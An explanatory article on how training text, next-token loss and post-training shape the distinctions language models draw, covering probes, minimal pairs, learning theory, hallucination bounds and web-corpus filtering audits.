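# How Training Text and Training Objectives Shape the Distinctions Language Models Draw

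## Training text, training objectives and what it means to draw a distinction

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It writes by picking one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learned to do this from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and were then trained further to answer people. Such a model responds to some differences and ignores others. It will nearly always put "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys", but it may give the same cheerful reply to a joke and to an insult. Which differences it responds to depends largely on the text it learned from and on what its developers trained it to do with that text.

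### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed list. The pretraining corpus is the text on which a model first learns to predict. Most of it usually comes from automatic crawls of the web, and developers add Wikipedia, books, academic papers and computer code. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model with a list of 128,896 tokens and a pretraining corpus of 7.1 trillion tokens.

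Pretraining repeats one exercise. The model receives the beginning of a real passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then computes the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the passage continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53 nats. The software then adjusts the model's numerical parameters slightly to lower the average loss.

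If the corpus continues this phrase with those four words in exactly those proportions, the average loss is 1.214 nats, the lowest that any set of probabilities can achieve. A model that gave each word a probability of one quarter would have an average loss of 1.386 nats. The difference of about 0.17 nats is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the text.

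So a model achieves the lowest loss by matching frequencies in the text, whether or not these match frequencies in the world. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that he". If "he" follows "The professor said that" in the corpus more often than professors are men, the model with the lowest loss will reproduce the corpus frequency.

### From base model to assistant

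Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain and what look like scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, gives George W. Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

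Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep training with the same log loss, but on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the response that someone judged better more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a fixed rule (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). For example, the rule might check the answer to a sum.

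Lambert notes that supervised fine-tuning trains a model token by token towards one given response, while preference training compares whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid. This makes preference training a plausible stage for a model to lose habits that the base model had.

Base models and assistants are less distinct than their names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with fully public training data. The main training run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which the researchers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A base model trained this way has already seen a good deal of text that looks like an assistant at work, so comparing it with its post-trained version does not quite isolate the effect of teaching a model to answer.

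### Representing, recognising and producing

A distinction is a difference between two inputs, or between two continuations, that a model must take into account to be right. For example, suppose someone cancels dinner at short notice and the friend who was going to cook replies, "It's fine." The friend may mean it or may be hurt. A model helping to draft the next message must treat these cases differently, because the message should apologize if the friend is hurt and suggest a new date if the friend means it.

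A model could draw this distinction in three senses, and people often take one as proof of another. It represents the distinction if its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, differ consistently between the hurt friend and the unbothered one. It recognises the distinction if it answers correctly when someone asks, "Is the friend upset?" It produces the distinction if its writing differs in the right way when nobody has mentioned the friend's feelings. In a story, for example, it might have the hurt friend go quiet for a week and the other one suggest Thursday.

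A model's probabilities and its answers to direct questions can disagree about which sentence is grammatical. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar by comparing the probabilities each model gave to a good and a bad sentence, and by asking the model which was better. Every model beat chance by both methods, but the two methods agreed only weakly on individual items, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when tested by probability, while larger models did better when asked.

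A model can also fail to recognise its own output as AI-written. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German chat messages and later asked both models whether a person or an AI had written each one. Across five wordings of the question, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

### Minimal pairs

Researchers usually test whether a model's probabilities respect a distinction by using minimal pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one respect, and one is right and the other wrong. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) cites "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie", from a large collection of such pairs known as BLiMP. The model passes if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. It needs no extra training and doesn't have to answer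 a question, which would test more than grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet" with their probabilities after a question about which word comes next. A model can fail the question because it handles questions badly, and Hu and Levy conclude that such failures do not prove that the model lacks the grammatical generalisation.

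Grammar tests compare pairs of sentences because a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) assume that a writer has a message and puts it into words, with or without an error. The probability of a sentence is then roughly the probability of the message times the probability of wording it that way. When two sentences carry the same message, the first factor cancels, and the remaining difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. When the messages differ, that difference can outweigh the effect of grammar. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

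The two English-language models that Hu and colleagues tested chose correctly in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and computed how often a random good one outscored a random bad one, no scoring method got above 0.75, where chance is 0.5. This poor separation is only weak evidence that the models have the grammar wrong, because we would expect it even from a model that had the grammar right. Critics object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another.

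The same design works for the dinner example. Two scenes differ only in whether the friend had been cooking since noon or had been hoping for an early night, and the test compares the probability of "and hung up" after "It's fine" in each. A difference in the expected direction shows that the model's probabilities depend on that detail, but not that the model would often write either ending when generating freely.

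### Linear probes

A model's probabilities are the last step of a long computation, and the model may represent a difference that has little effect on them. To detect such differences, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. They do this without changing the language model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites 2017 work by Alain and Bengio as an influential early example.

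Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from existing text collections and corrupted a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few tokens. They ran both versions through a base model, recorded its internal state at the last token, and trained a classifier, or probe, on those states to tell intact sentences from corrupted ones. On grammaticality benchmarks not used in training, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities did. Probability did better on pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, which suggests that the probe had found something closer to grammar than to general likelihood. The probe also carried over to other languages. Fitted to Google's Gemma-2-9B on English alone, it scored 0.83 on Swedish against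 0.66 for probability, although probability did slightly better on Dutch minimal pairs.

A high probe score can mislead, because the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a control for one such correlate, string probability. The probe is trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe that only tracks probability should score at chance on new material. A low score is also inconclusive. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment covering 72 combinations of task and model. In 5 of them, internal vectors steered the output even though three different decoders had failed to read the answer from the model's states. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026)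 concludes that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the network to represent the property linearly.

### Four places where a distinction can be lost

Suppose a model suggests the same breezy reply to both versions of "It's fine." The cause could lie in any of four places.

A model cannot learn a distinction from text that does not record it. Chat logs keep the words but leave out facial expressions, pauses and usually feelings. The model cannot learn what a sender felt if nothing in the corpus connects similar situations with senders' feelings. Developers can also create such gaps on purpose by filtering the text. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on text without toxic passages write somewhat less toxic prose but are also worse at detecting toxicity.

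**The objective gives little reward for learning this distinction.** The training text may contain the evidence, since novels describe hurt feelings. But after "It's fine", the next few words are often the same whether or not the friend is hurt, so a model that ignores the difference receives only a small penalty on a few rare tokens. The size of the penalty depends on how common the case is and how much the continuations differ, and the theory of next-token prediction makes this dependence exact.

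**Post-training suppresses the distinction.** The base model may continue the two scenes differently. If the people comparing responses always favour the upbeat one, preference training will push the model towards giving the same reply to both scenes. Post-training does not always do this kind of harm. Laubrock found that it made models worse, on average, at judging whether a text was AI-written, but corrected several base models' answers about whether negated statements were true.

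**A model can represent a distinction that its answers don't use.** A probe might separate hurt friends from unbothered ones almost perfectly while the model's answer is that everyone is fine. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified what abilities a query called for in 94.02% of cases, while the model's own answers were correct in 68.04%.

Post-training can cause a model's answers not to reflect a distinction the model represents, so the last two failures overlap. Comparing the model with its base model helps to tell them apart. If the base model used the distinction in its answers and the post-trained model does not, post-training is a likely cause. If a probe can read the distinction in both models but neither uses it, the connection from internal state to answer probably never existed.

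### Upstream assumptions, remedies and readings

An upstream assumption is a choice about what text to collect, what to filter or what to optimise, made before anyone uses the model, that limits what its outputs can show. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3.36-billion-parameter design from scratch on 60 billion tokens from each of three web corpora. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, scored best on school-science questions, while the one trained on the older and more general C4 scored best on two tests of everyday common sense. Someone who saw only the science scores would call the first model better, although the difference came from the choice of corpus. Because the corpora differ in many ways, Kim and colleagues also varied which documents they selected from a single corpus, keeping the number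 of tokens fixed. Selecting documents whose vocabulary resembled that of seven target tests raised accuracy on those tests and produced no trend on four others.

The right fix depends on where the distinction was lost. If the text never recorded people's feelings, rewording the question won't recover them, and the developer needs other text or voice recordings. If the text has the evidence but the objective gives it little weight, more of the same mixture helps slowly, and it may be better to weight the relevant passages more heavily or train on the judgment directly. If post-training suppressed the distinction, the developer needs different preference data or has to go back to the base model. If the model already represents the distinction, the developer can read it with a probe or try light fine-tuning. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning substantially improved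 answers about geometric relations, but cautions that it can change the representation as well as how the model uses it to answer. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, points out that a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks the concept or has it but doesn't express it, and that only the first case calls for better pretraining.

The inferences a reader may draw from the breezy reply also depend on its cause. If the training text doesn't record the difference, the reply is evidence of what people write down, not of how often they are hurt. If the reward for learning the difference was too small, a search of the corpus may still show it plainly. If later training suppressed the difference, the reply is evidence about the raters' taste more than about the corpus. And if the model represents the difference but doesn't use it in its answer,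 the reply understates what the model represents, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot tell the difference.

For most models, outsiders cannot easily choose among these readings because the upstream assumptions are not public. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model entries. All 41 listed the stages of training and 37 gave the amount of data, but only two met the audit's standard for reporting which languages the corpus contained, and only three met its standard for reporting which kinds of text.

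## What next-token prediction rewards: the theory

Even perfect probabilities leave some log loss, the entropy of the text, and training cannot change it. Training can only lower the rest, the KL divergence between the text's probabilities and the model's. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove this for whole documents:

loss per token = (entropy of the document distribution + KL divergence) ÷ document length

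Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the distribution its training text is drawn from, whether or not that distribution reflects the world accurately. If the source overstates how many professors are men, training on more text from it brings the model closer to the overstated figure. To change the figure that training moves the model toward, a developer would have to change the mixture of sources.

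### What a distinction is worth

Suppose the friend who says "It's fine" is hurt in some scenes and unbothered in others. A model that ignores the difference has to give both kinds of scene the same probabilities for the next token. Its best option is the average of the two true distributions, weighted by how common each kind of scene is. The extra loss at such a token is then the average KL divergence between the true distributions and this compromise. At tokens where the distinction makes no difference, the model loses nothing by ignoring it. Therefore:

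worth of a distinction = share of tokens where it matters × average loss saved at those tokens

Knowing which of two kinds of context a token follows reduces the loss per token by at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on average. This maximum occurs when both kinds are equally common and never share a next token. If such a distinction matters at one token in a million, it changes the average loss by 0.000000693 nats. Instella-MoE's pretraining corpus of 7.1 trillion tokens would contain 7.1 million such tokens. A corpus can therefore hold plenty of evidence for a distinction that hardly affects the average loss.

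Most distinctions reduce the loss by less than ln 2 where they matter, because the continuations overlap. Suppose "and hung up" follows "It's fine" 10% of the time when the friend is hurt and 2% of the time otherwise, the two scenes are equally common, and nothing else differs. A model that gives 6% in both cases has an average loss 0.015 nats higher than one that distinguishes them, which is about one forty-fifth of ln 2. The maximum reduction is also smaller when one scene is rarer than the other. If the friend is hurt in only one scene in a hundred, the average reduction cannot exceed 0.056 nats, even when the continuations never overlap.

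Knowing a yes-or-no fact in advance saves at most ln 2 nats over a whole continuation, however long, compared with learning it along the way. The friend's mood may affect dozens of later sentences, but a good predictor can infer it from those sentences and then loses nothing more from not having known it in advance. A model loses more than ln 2 nats only if it never infers the fact.

Two models with the same average loss can therefore differ greatly in the rare distinctions they draw. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) gives an example from small models compressed by storing their parameters less precisely. Compressed LFM2.5-1.2B had a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) of 24.8 and could define 60.4% of a set of rare words. Compressed Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of 25.0 and could define 29.1%. The models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities are only roughly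 comparable, but a gap this large in word knowledge would be hard to guess from them.

### Which contexts a perfect predictor must keep apart

The formula gives how much worse prediction gets when a model ignores a distinction. Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, describes which distinctions affect prediction at all. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield group two histories together if and only if they have the same probabilities for every possible future. They call each group a causal state. One can build these groups in steps, first putting together all histories with the same distribution for the next token, then splitting the groups where the distributions for the next two tokens differ, then the next three, and so on. The final groups keep everything in the past that helps to predict the future. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* shows that they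 are also minimal, meaning that any other grouping that predicts equally well can only divide causal states further, apart from exceptions of zero probability.

A perfect predictor need not distinguish two contexts that have the same distribution of continuations. If chat logs continue the same way whether or not the sender was hurt, the two cases belong to one causal state, and even unlimited training on those logs would not reward a model for distinguishing them.

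Two contexts can also share a next-token distribution but belong to different causal states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. If an observer starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01", the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the 0 is equally likely to be the random digit or the start of a new cycle. But the digit after that is always 0 following "01", and 0 only a quarter of the time following "10".

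To test whether trained models keep such contexts apart, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An ideal observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens holds a belief state, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every token. Contexts that lead to the same belief state have the same probabilities for all future tokens.

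For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final internal state to the belief states, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the fitting method.

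Another process emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely followed distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and much less closely those between next-token predictions (0.31). So a model trained only to predict the next token also represented differences that matter only for later tokens. But the researchers found this structure only when they combined all the layers. The final layer had lost part of it, presumably because the next token did not depend on that part, so a probe of the final layer alone would have missed it.

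These are toy processes with a handful of hidden states, and English has no known list of hidden states to compare with. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) gets closer to real text. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents while nudging its internal state in one of eight directions. The direction was the hidden variable, and it changed from time to time according to a fixed random rule. A 110-million-parameter model trained from scratch on these documents came to track the direction. A linear map from its internal states identified the direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model.

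The planted variable supplied about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence at every token. That is roughly 100,000 times the value of the one-in-a-million distinction, so we can infer little from the experiment about distinctions that rare. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that predictions about the future must be similar for contexts with nearby belief states. Merging those contexts therefore increases the loss only slightly, and a model with limited capacity may well do it.

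Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report models that merge states that, in theory, a perfect predictor would distinguish. They fine-tuned models trained on sequences, such as the moves of the board game Othello, on many small invented tasks and watched how they generalised. A model that relies on the board position should treat two move sequences alike when they lead to the same board, and usually differently when they don't. The models instead tended to group boards that allowed the same legal next moves. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

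This finding is compatible with that of Shai and colleagues, who tested whether information can be read from a model's internal states, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested which information a model relies on when it learns something new. Two different boards with the same legal next moves usually lead to different later moves, so a perfect predictor would distinguish them, and the models may have done so internally. But learning to predict well evidently did not make them generalise on the basis of the board.

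### Telling the model's text from the corpus

Real models are not perfect predictors. Cao and Vempala ask how different a model's text can be from its training text when its loss is close to the minimum. They define a distinguisher as a test that takes the beginning of a document and the next k tokens and returns 0 or 1. For example, it might return 1 if a bracket stays open, or if a friend who was just insulted replies cheerfully. To measure the distinguisher's advantage, the model is given the beginnings of real documents to continue. The advantage is how often the test returns 1 on the model's continuations minus how often it returns 1 on the real ones, averaged over all positions in the documents.

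For any such test,

advantage ≤ √(k × excess loss per token ÷ 2)

where the excess loss is the KL divergence per token, the part of the loss that better prediction could remove. The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, by which two distributions can differ in the probability of any event by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. The divergence over k tokens is the sum of the divergences at each token, so on average it is at most k times the excess loss. Averaging over positions preserves the inequality because the square root is a concave function.

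With an excess loss of 0.002 nats per token, the advantage of any test on ten-token windows is at most 0.1, meaning that the test returns 1 on the model's text at most 10 percentage points more often than on real text. For thousand-token windows the bound is 1, which is no restriction. In practice, nobody can calculate the excess loss from a training run, because nobody knows the entropy of the text.

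If a test has an advantage of α, one can improve the model by multiplying the probabilities of the continuations on which the test returns 1 by e^−α, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Overlapping windows would interfere with each other, so this boosting step changes only every k-th window, starting from whichever offset helps most. Cao and Vempala prove that the boosting step lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token and that a slightly larger network can carry it out.

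If a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by more than ε²/4k, then no test up to a certain size has an advantage above ε, because boosting could otherwise use that test to build a better network. For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the threshold is 0.00025 nats. Minimising the loss rules out all such tests at once, even if the developer doesn't know any of them. This is a good reason to expect next-token prediction to teach grammar and coherence over longer stretches, although nobody trains for them separately.

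The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a memory from token to token, and not transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which the usual training methods do not guarantee. It also concerns the true source of the documents and doesn't establish how much text a developer needs. The network may need a running time that grows exponentially with k, and this is hard to avoid for some text, such as documents that state a large number followed by its prime factors. A test can check the factors quickly by multiplying them, but no known method can find them quickly on an ordinary computer.

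The averaging over positions matters most for rare distinctions. Suppose a model continues every scene with a hurt friend wrongly, and these scenes account for one position in a million. Even a perfect test for this error has an advantage of at most one in a million, so the model can fail at the distinction completely and still satisfy the theorem for any ε one could hope to reach. The network size that the theorem guarantees is sufficient grows as 1/ε⁴, so tightening ε from 0.1 to one in a million multiplies it by 10²⁰. A much smaller network might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

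Averaging can hide a failure within a single long document as well. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They prove that if a transformer copies every prefix of some infinite string with complete certainty, then at every large enough length there is another string that it copies wrongly, and its average loss on these strings approaches zero as they get longer. For example, a model that reliably copies a long run of zeros may also produce only zeros when the last digit should be 1. Averaging divides the loss on that one wrong digit by the length of the string, which makes it negligible. The training signal from that string vanishes too.

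The proof assumes that the model always picks its most likely token, that the loss on any single token is limited, and that the model uses one of today's common methods of encoding positions. In tests with Google's Gemma 3 4B, the losses on the two strings converged as the strings got longer, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The measurements were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

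### The order in which models learn skills

A model may still learn a distinction that brings only a small reward, but learn it late. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. Each piece lowers the loss on the tokens that need it. Leaving a piece unlearned therefore raises the average loss by how often the piece is needed times how much it lowers the loss per use, which is the same product as the worth of a distinction. If every piece lowers the loss by the same amount per use, well-trained models should learn the most used pieces first.

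Michaud and colleagues also assume that how often each piece is needed follows a power law, with the k-th most used piece needed in proportion to 1/k^(α+1). Adding up the extra loss from every piece not yet learned gives an average loss that falls smoothly as the model grows, as researchers observe in practice. If a model also needs some fixed number of examples to learn a piece, more data lets it learn rarer pieces. With α = 0.4, ten times as much data lets the model learn about five times as many pieces.

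The researchers built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to check that this could happen. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, each one rather suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The pattern is less clear in ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens for the Pythia models, which are open models of different sizes trained on the same data. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain model size, but for most tokens it fell at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them draws on many pieces of knowledge. The toy task shows that discrete learning can produce a smooth curve, but not that language models learn this way. Finding actual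 frequency thresholds requires measurements on real text.

Factors other than frequency also affect the order in which a model learns distinctions. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent tasks, one of which appeared ten times less often. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although one would expect it to take ten times as long. The researchers attribute this to the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to the signal, so a rare task progresses slowly throughout. A rule that uses only the direction of the signal follows the common task until the network has learned it, then moves at full speed on the rare one. Adam, a widely used optimiser, falls in between. The time a model takes to learn a distinction therefore depends on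 more than the distinction's worth in nats.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, keep the idea that models learn discrete pieces but also account for how difficult each piece is. In their account, a model first learns the piece with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity, which is how hard the piece is to learn given what the model already knows. For example, a network trained to compute x⁸ may do better to learn squaring first and apply it three times. When the researchers made artificial tasks equally complex, the more frequent tasks were learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When some tasks built on others, the order depended on their relative frequency. With nearly equal frequencies, the network learned the simpler parent task first. When the task that built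 on it appeared five times as often, the network mostly learned that task without first learning the parent.

This account gives more reason to expect models to learn rare distinctions that resemble common ones. Scenes in which someone says "It's fine" and doesn't mean it may be rare, but many characters in novels hide their feelings. If a model has learned from those characters to recognise concealed hurt, the dinner scene adds little difficulty. An equally useful distinction that resembles nothing else in the corpus would be harder to learn. Minniti and colleagues tested their theory on logical puzzles and on turning numerals into English number names, so applying it to human feelings is a guess. They also list explanations of the smooth loss curve that do not rely on separate skills, such as a model gradually resolving finer detail in its data.

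### Facts that follow no pattern

Some distinctions cannot be learned from other examples. For instance, most people's birthdays cannot be inferred from their names. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes factual errors likely even when the training text contains no mistakes. For example, a base model's training text may not include a particular person's birthday. A model with low loss imitates the text, so it will still name a date about as often as the text does in similar places. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the date it names will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

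How often this happens depends on how many of the birthdays are new to the model. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the items that appear exactly once in a sample. Their share of the sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not fall on the birthdays seen once, because the model may have memorised those, and they are used only to estimate how many others are missing.

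The exact result for N training statements, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. With 20% seen once, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%. With only a million statements it falls to about 8%, because the third term is then much larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the share seen once, so no proof could raise the bound much for large N.

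δ is the term that depends on the training objective. For all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their combined frequency in the text. If that total were too high or too low, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore has δ = 0 at a minimum of the loss.

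The birthday result is a special case of a link between how often a model writes errors and how well it can tell errors from valid statements. Any language model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model writes errors is at least about twice this classifier's misclassification rate, minus small corrections. A calibrated model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones.

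The argument covers only base models that fit their text well, so it does not show that every language model must make such errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes none, but it has a high loss because it predicts the corpus badly. Post-training optimises a different objective and can teach a model to abstain. The birthday bound also assumes that facts are independent and random and that questions come from the same source as the training text. It would not apply to a birthday that the model could look up or work out from a horoscope.

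Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that, within a simpler version of the theory, a model that gives up calibration could avoid these errors only by saying nothing new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that do not appear in its training text. If at most one in a thousand of these unseen statements can be true, then with at least 95% probability, at least 98% of the model's innovation rate goes to false statements. An earlier version of the argument, by Kalai and Vempala, included a correction that grew with the size of the corpus unless one made an additional assumption, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava remove the dependence on corpus size without that assumption.

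They also tested the idea on very simple models, trained on 2,350 customer reviews, that predict each word from the one to six words before it. The share of new outputs closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided whether each output could pass as a review, not whether it was true, so this is weak evidence about factual errors.

The theorem depends on the assumption that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is nearly right for strangers' birthdays but clearly wrong for arithmetic. The statement "7,412 + 1,309 = 8,721" may appear nowhere in a corpus, but a model that has learned to add can correctly assign it a higher probability than the same sum with a different answer.

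## What the training text records and leaves out: corpus audits

Next-token prediction moves a model towards the frequencies in its training text. These differ from the frequencies of the web because developers discard most of the very large crawl they collect. Researchers audit the result by counting what a corpus contains, or by running filters on texts of known origin to see which ones would be removed.

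### The path from web page to corpus

Suppose a woman in Manila blogs about cancelling dinner with her sister, who said "It's fine" and then didn't call for a week. She writes in English with some Tagalog, adds photographs and swears once. Her post connects a remark with the feeling behind it, which chat logs rarely do. The post must pass through about seven steps before a model can train on it, each based on an assumption about which text is worth including.

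Most developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages. They treat public pages as a good enough sample of what people write, although the archive lacks private messages and anything behind a login. Site owners can also opt out, and Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, point to a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites blocking AI crawlers.

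Software then extracts the main text and drops navigation menus and pictures. The pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), built for a Turkish model, works from the raw pages because Common Crawl's ready-made text files still contain menus. The extracted text may not make sense without the pictures. If a blogger used a photograph of an untouched plate to make a point, that point is missing from the corpus.

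Next, a language classifier scores how likely the page is to be in English, and the pipeline discards pages below a cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.99, depending on the classifier and the corpus. Using a single score treats each page as having one language, so the Tagalog in the post lowers its score.

Fixed rules come next. A widely used set, from DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, limits document length, repetition and the number of symbols, and requires some common English words. Good text that isn't shaped like ordinary prose, such as a poem or a list, may fail these rules. The C4 corpus also excludes every page containing a word from a block list, whatever the context, so a single swear word may be enough to remove a page.

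A quality classifier then scores the page by how closely it resembles examples that the developers consider good, on the assumption that this resemblance makes a page useful to a model. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the web pages in the corpus for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, are the top-scoring 10% of a crawl that had already passed rule-based filters and deduplication.

Deduplication removes near-copies. The *MoganBert-TR* pipeline breaks each page into runs of five words and compares numerical fingerprints of those runs. If two pages have a share s of their combined runs in common, the pipeline treats them as duplicates with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% when they share half their runs and 92% when they share four fifths. Deduplication relies on the assumption that repetition comes from copying and teaches a model nothing. That assumption is usually reasonable, but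 removing copies changes the frequencies that the model learns to match, because a joke that thousands of people reposted may count only once.

Finally, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deduplicated the web text, then sorted 8 trillion tokens of it into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each. They filtered these 480 groups by quality and changed the proportions of the topics, which assumes that developers can tell which proportions are right.

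### Early audits of quality filters

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, with a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of unfiltered web pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt this filter to see whose writing it favoured. Web pages rarely include information about their writers, so the researchers used 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which they could match to census and school data.

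Subject matter affected scores the most. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher, and those about sport scored about 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

Articles from larger schools and from more urban, educated and wealthy areas also scored higher on average. Each effect was small. Doubling the median home value, for example, added 1 point. Combined, though, the study's coefficients imply that a school in an entirely urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 13 points above a school of the same size in an entirely rural area where 15% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so they predict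 a school's score poorly.

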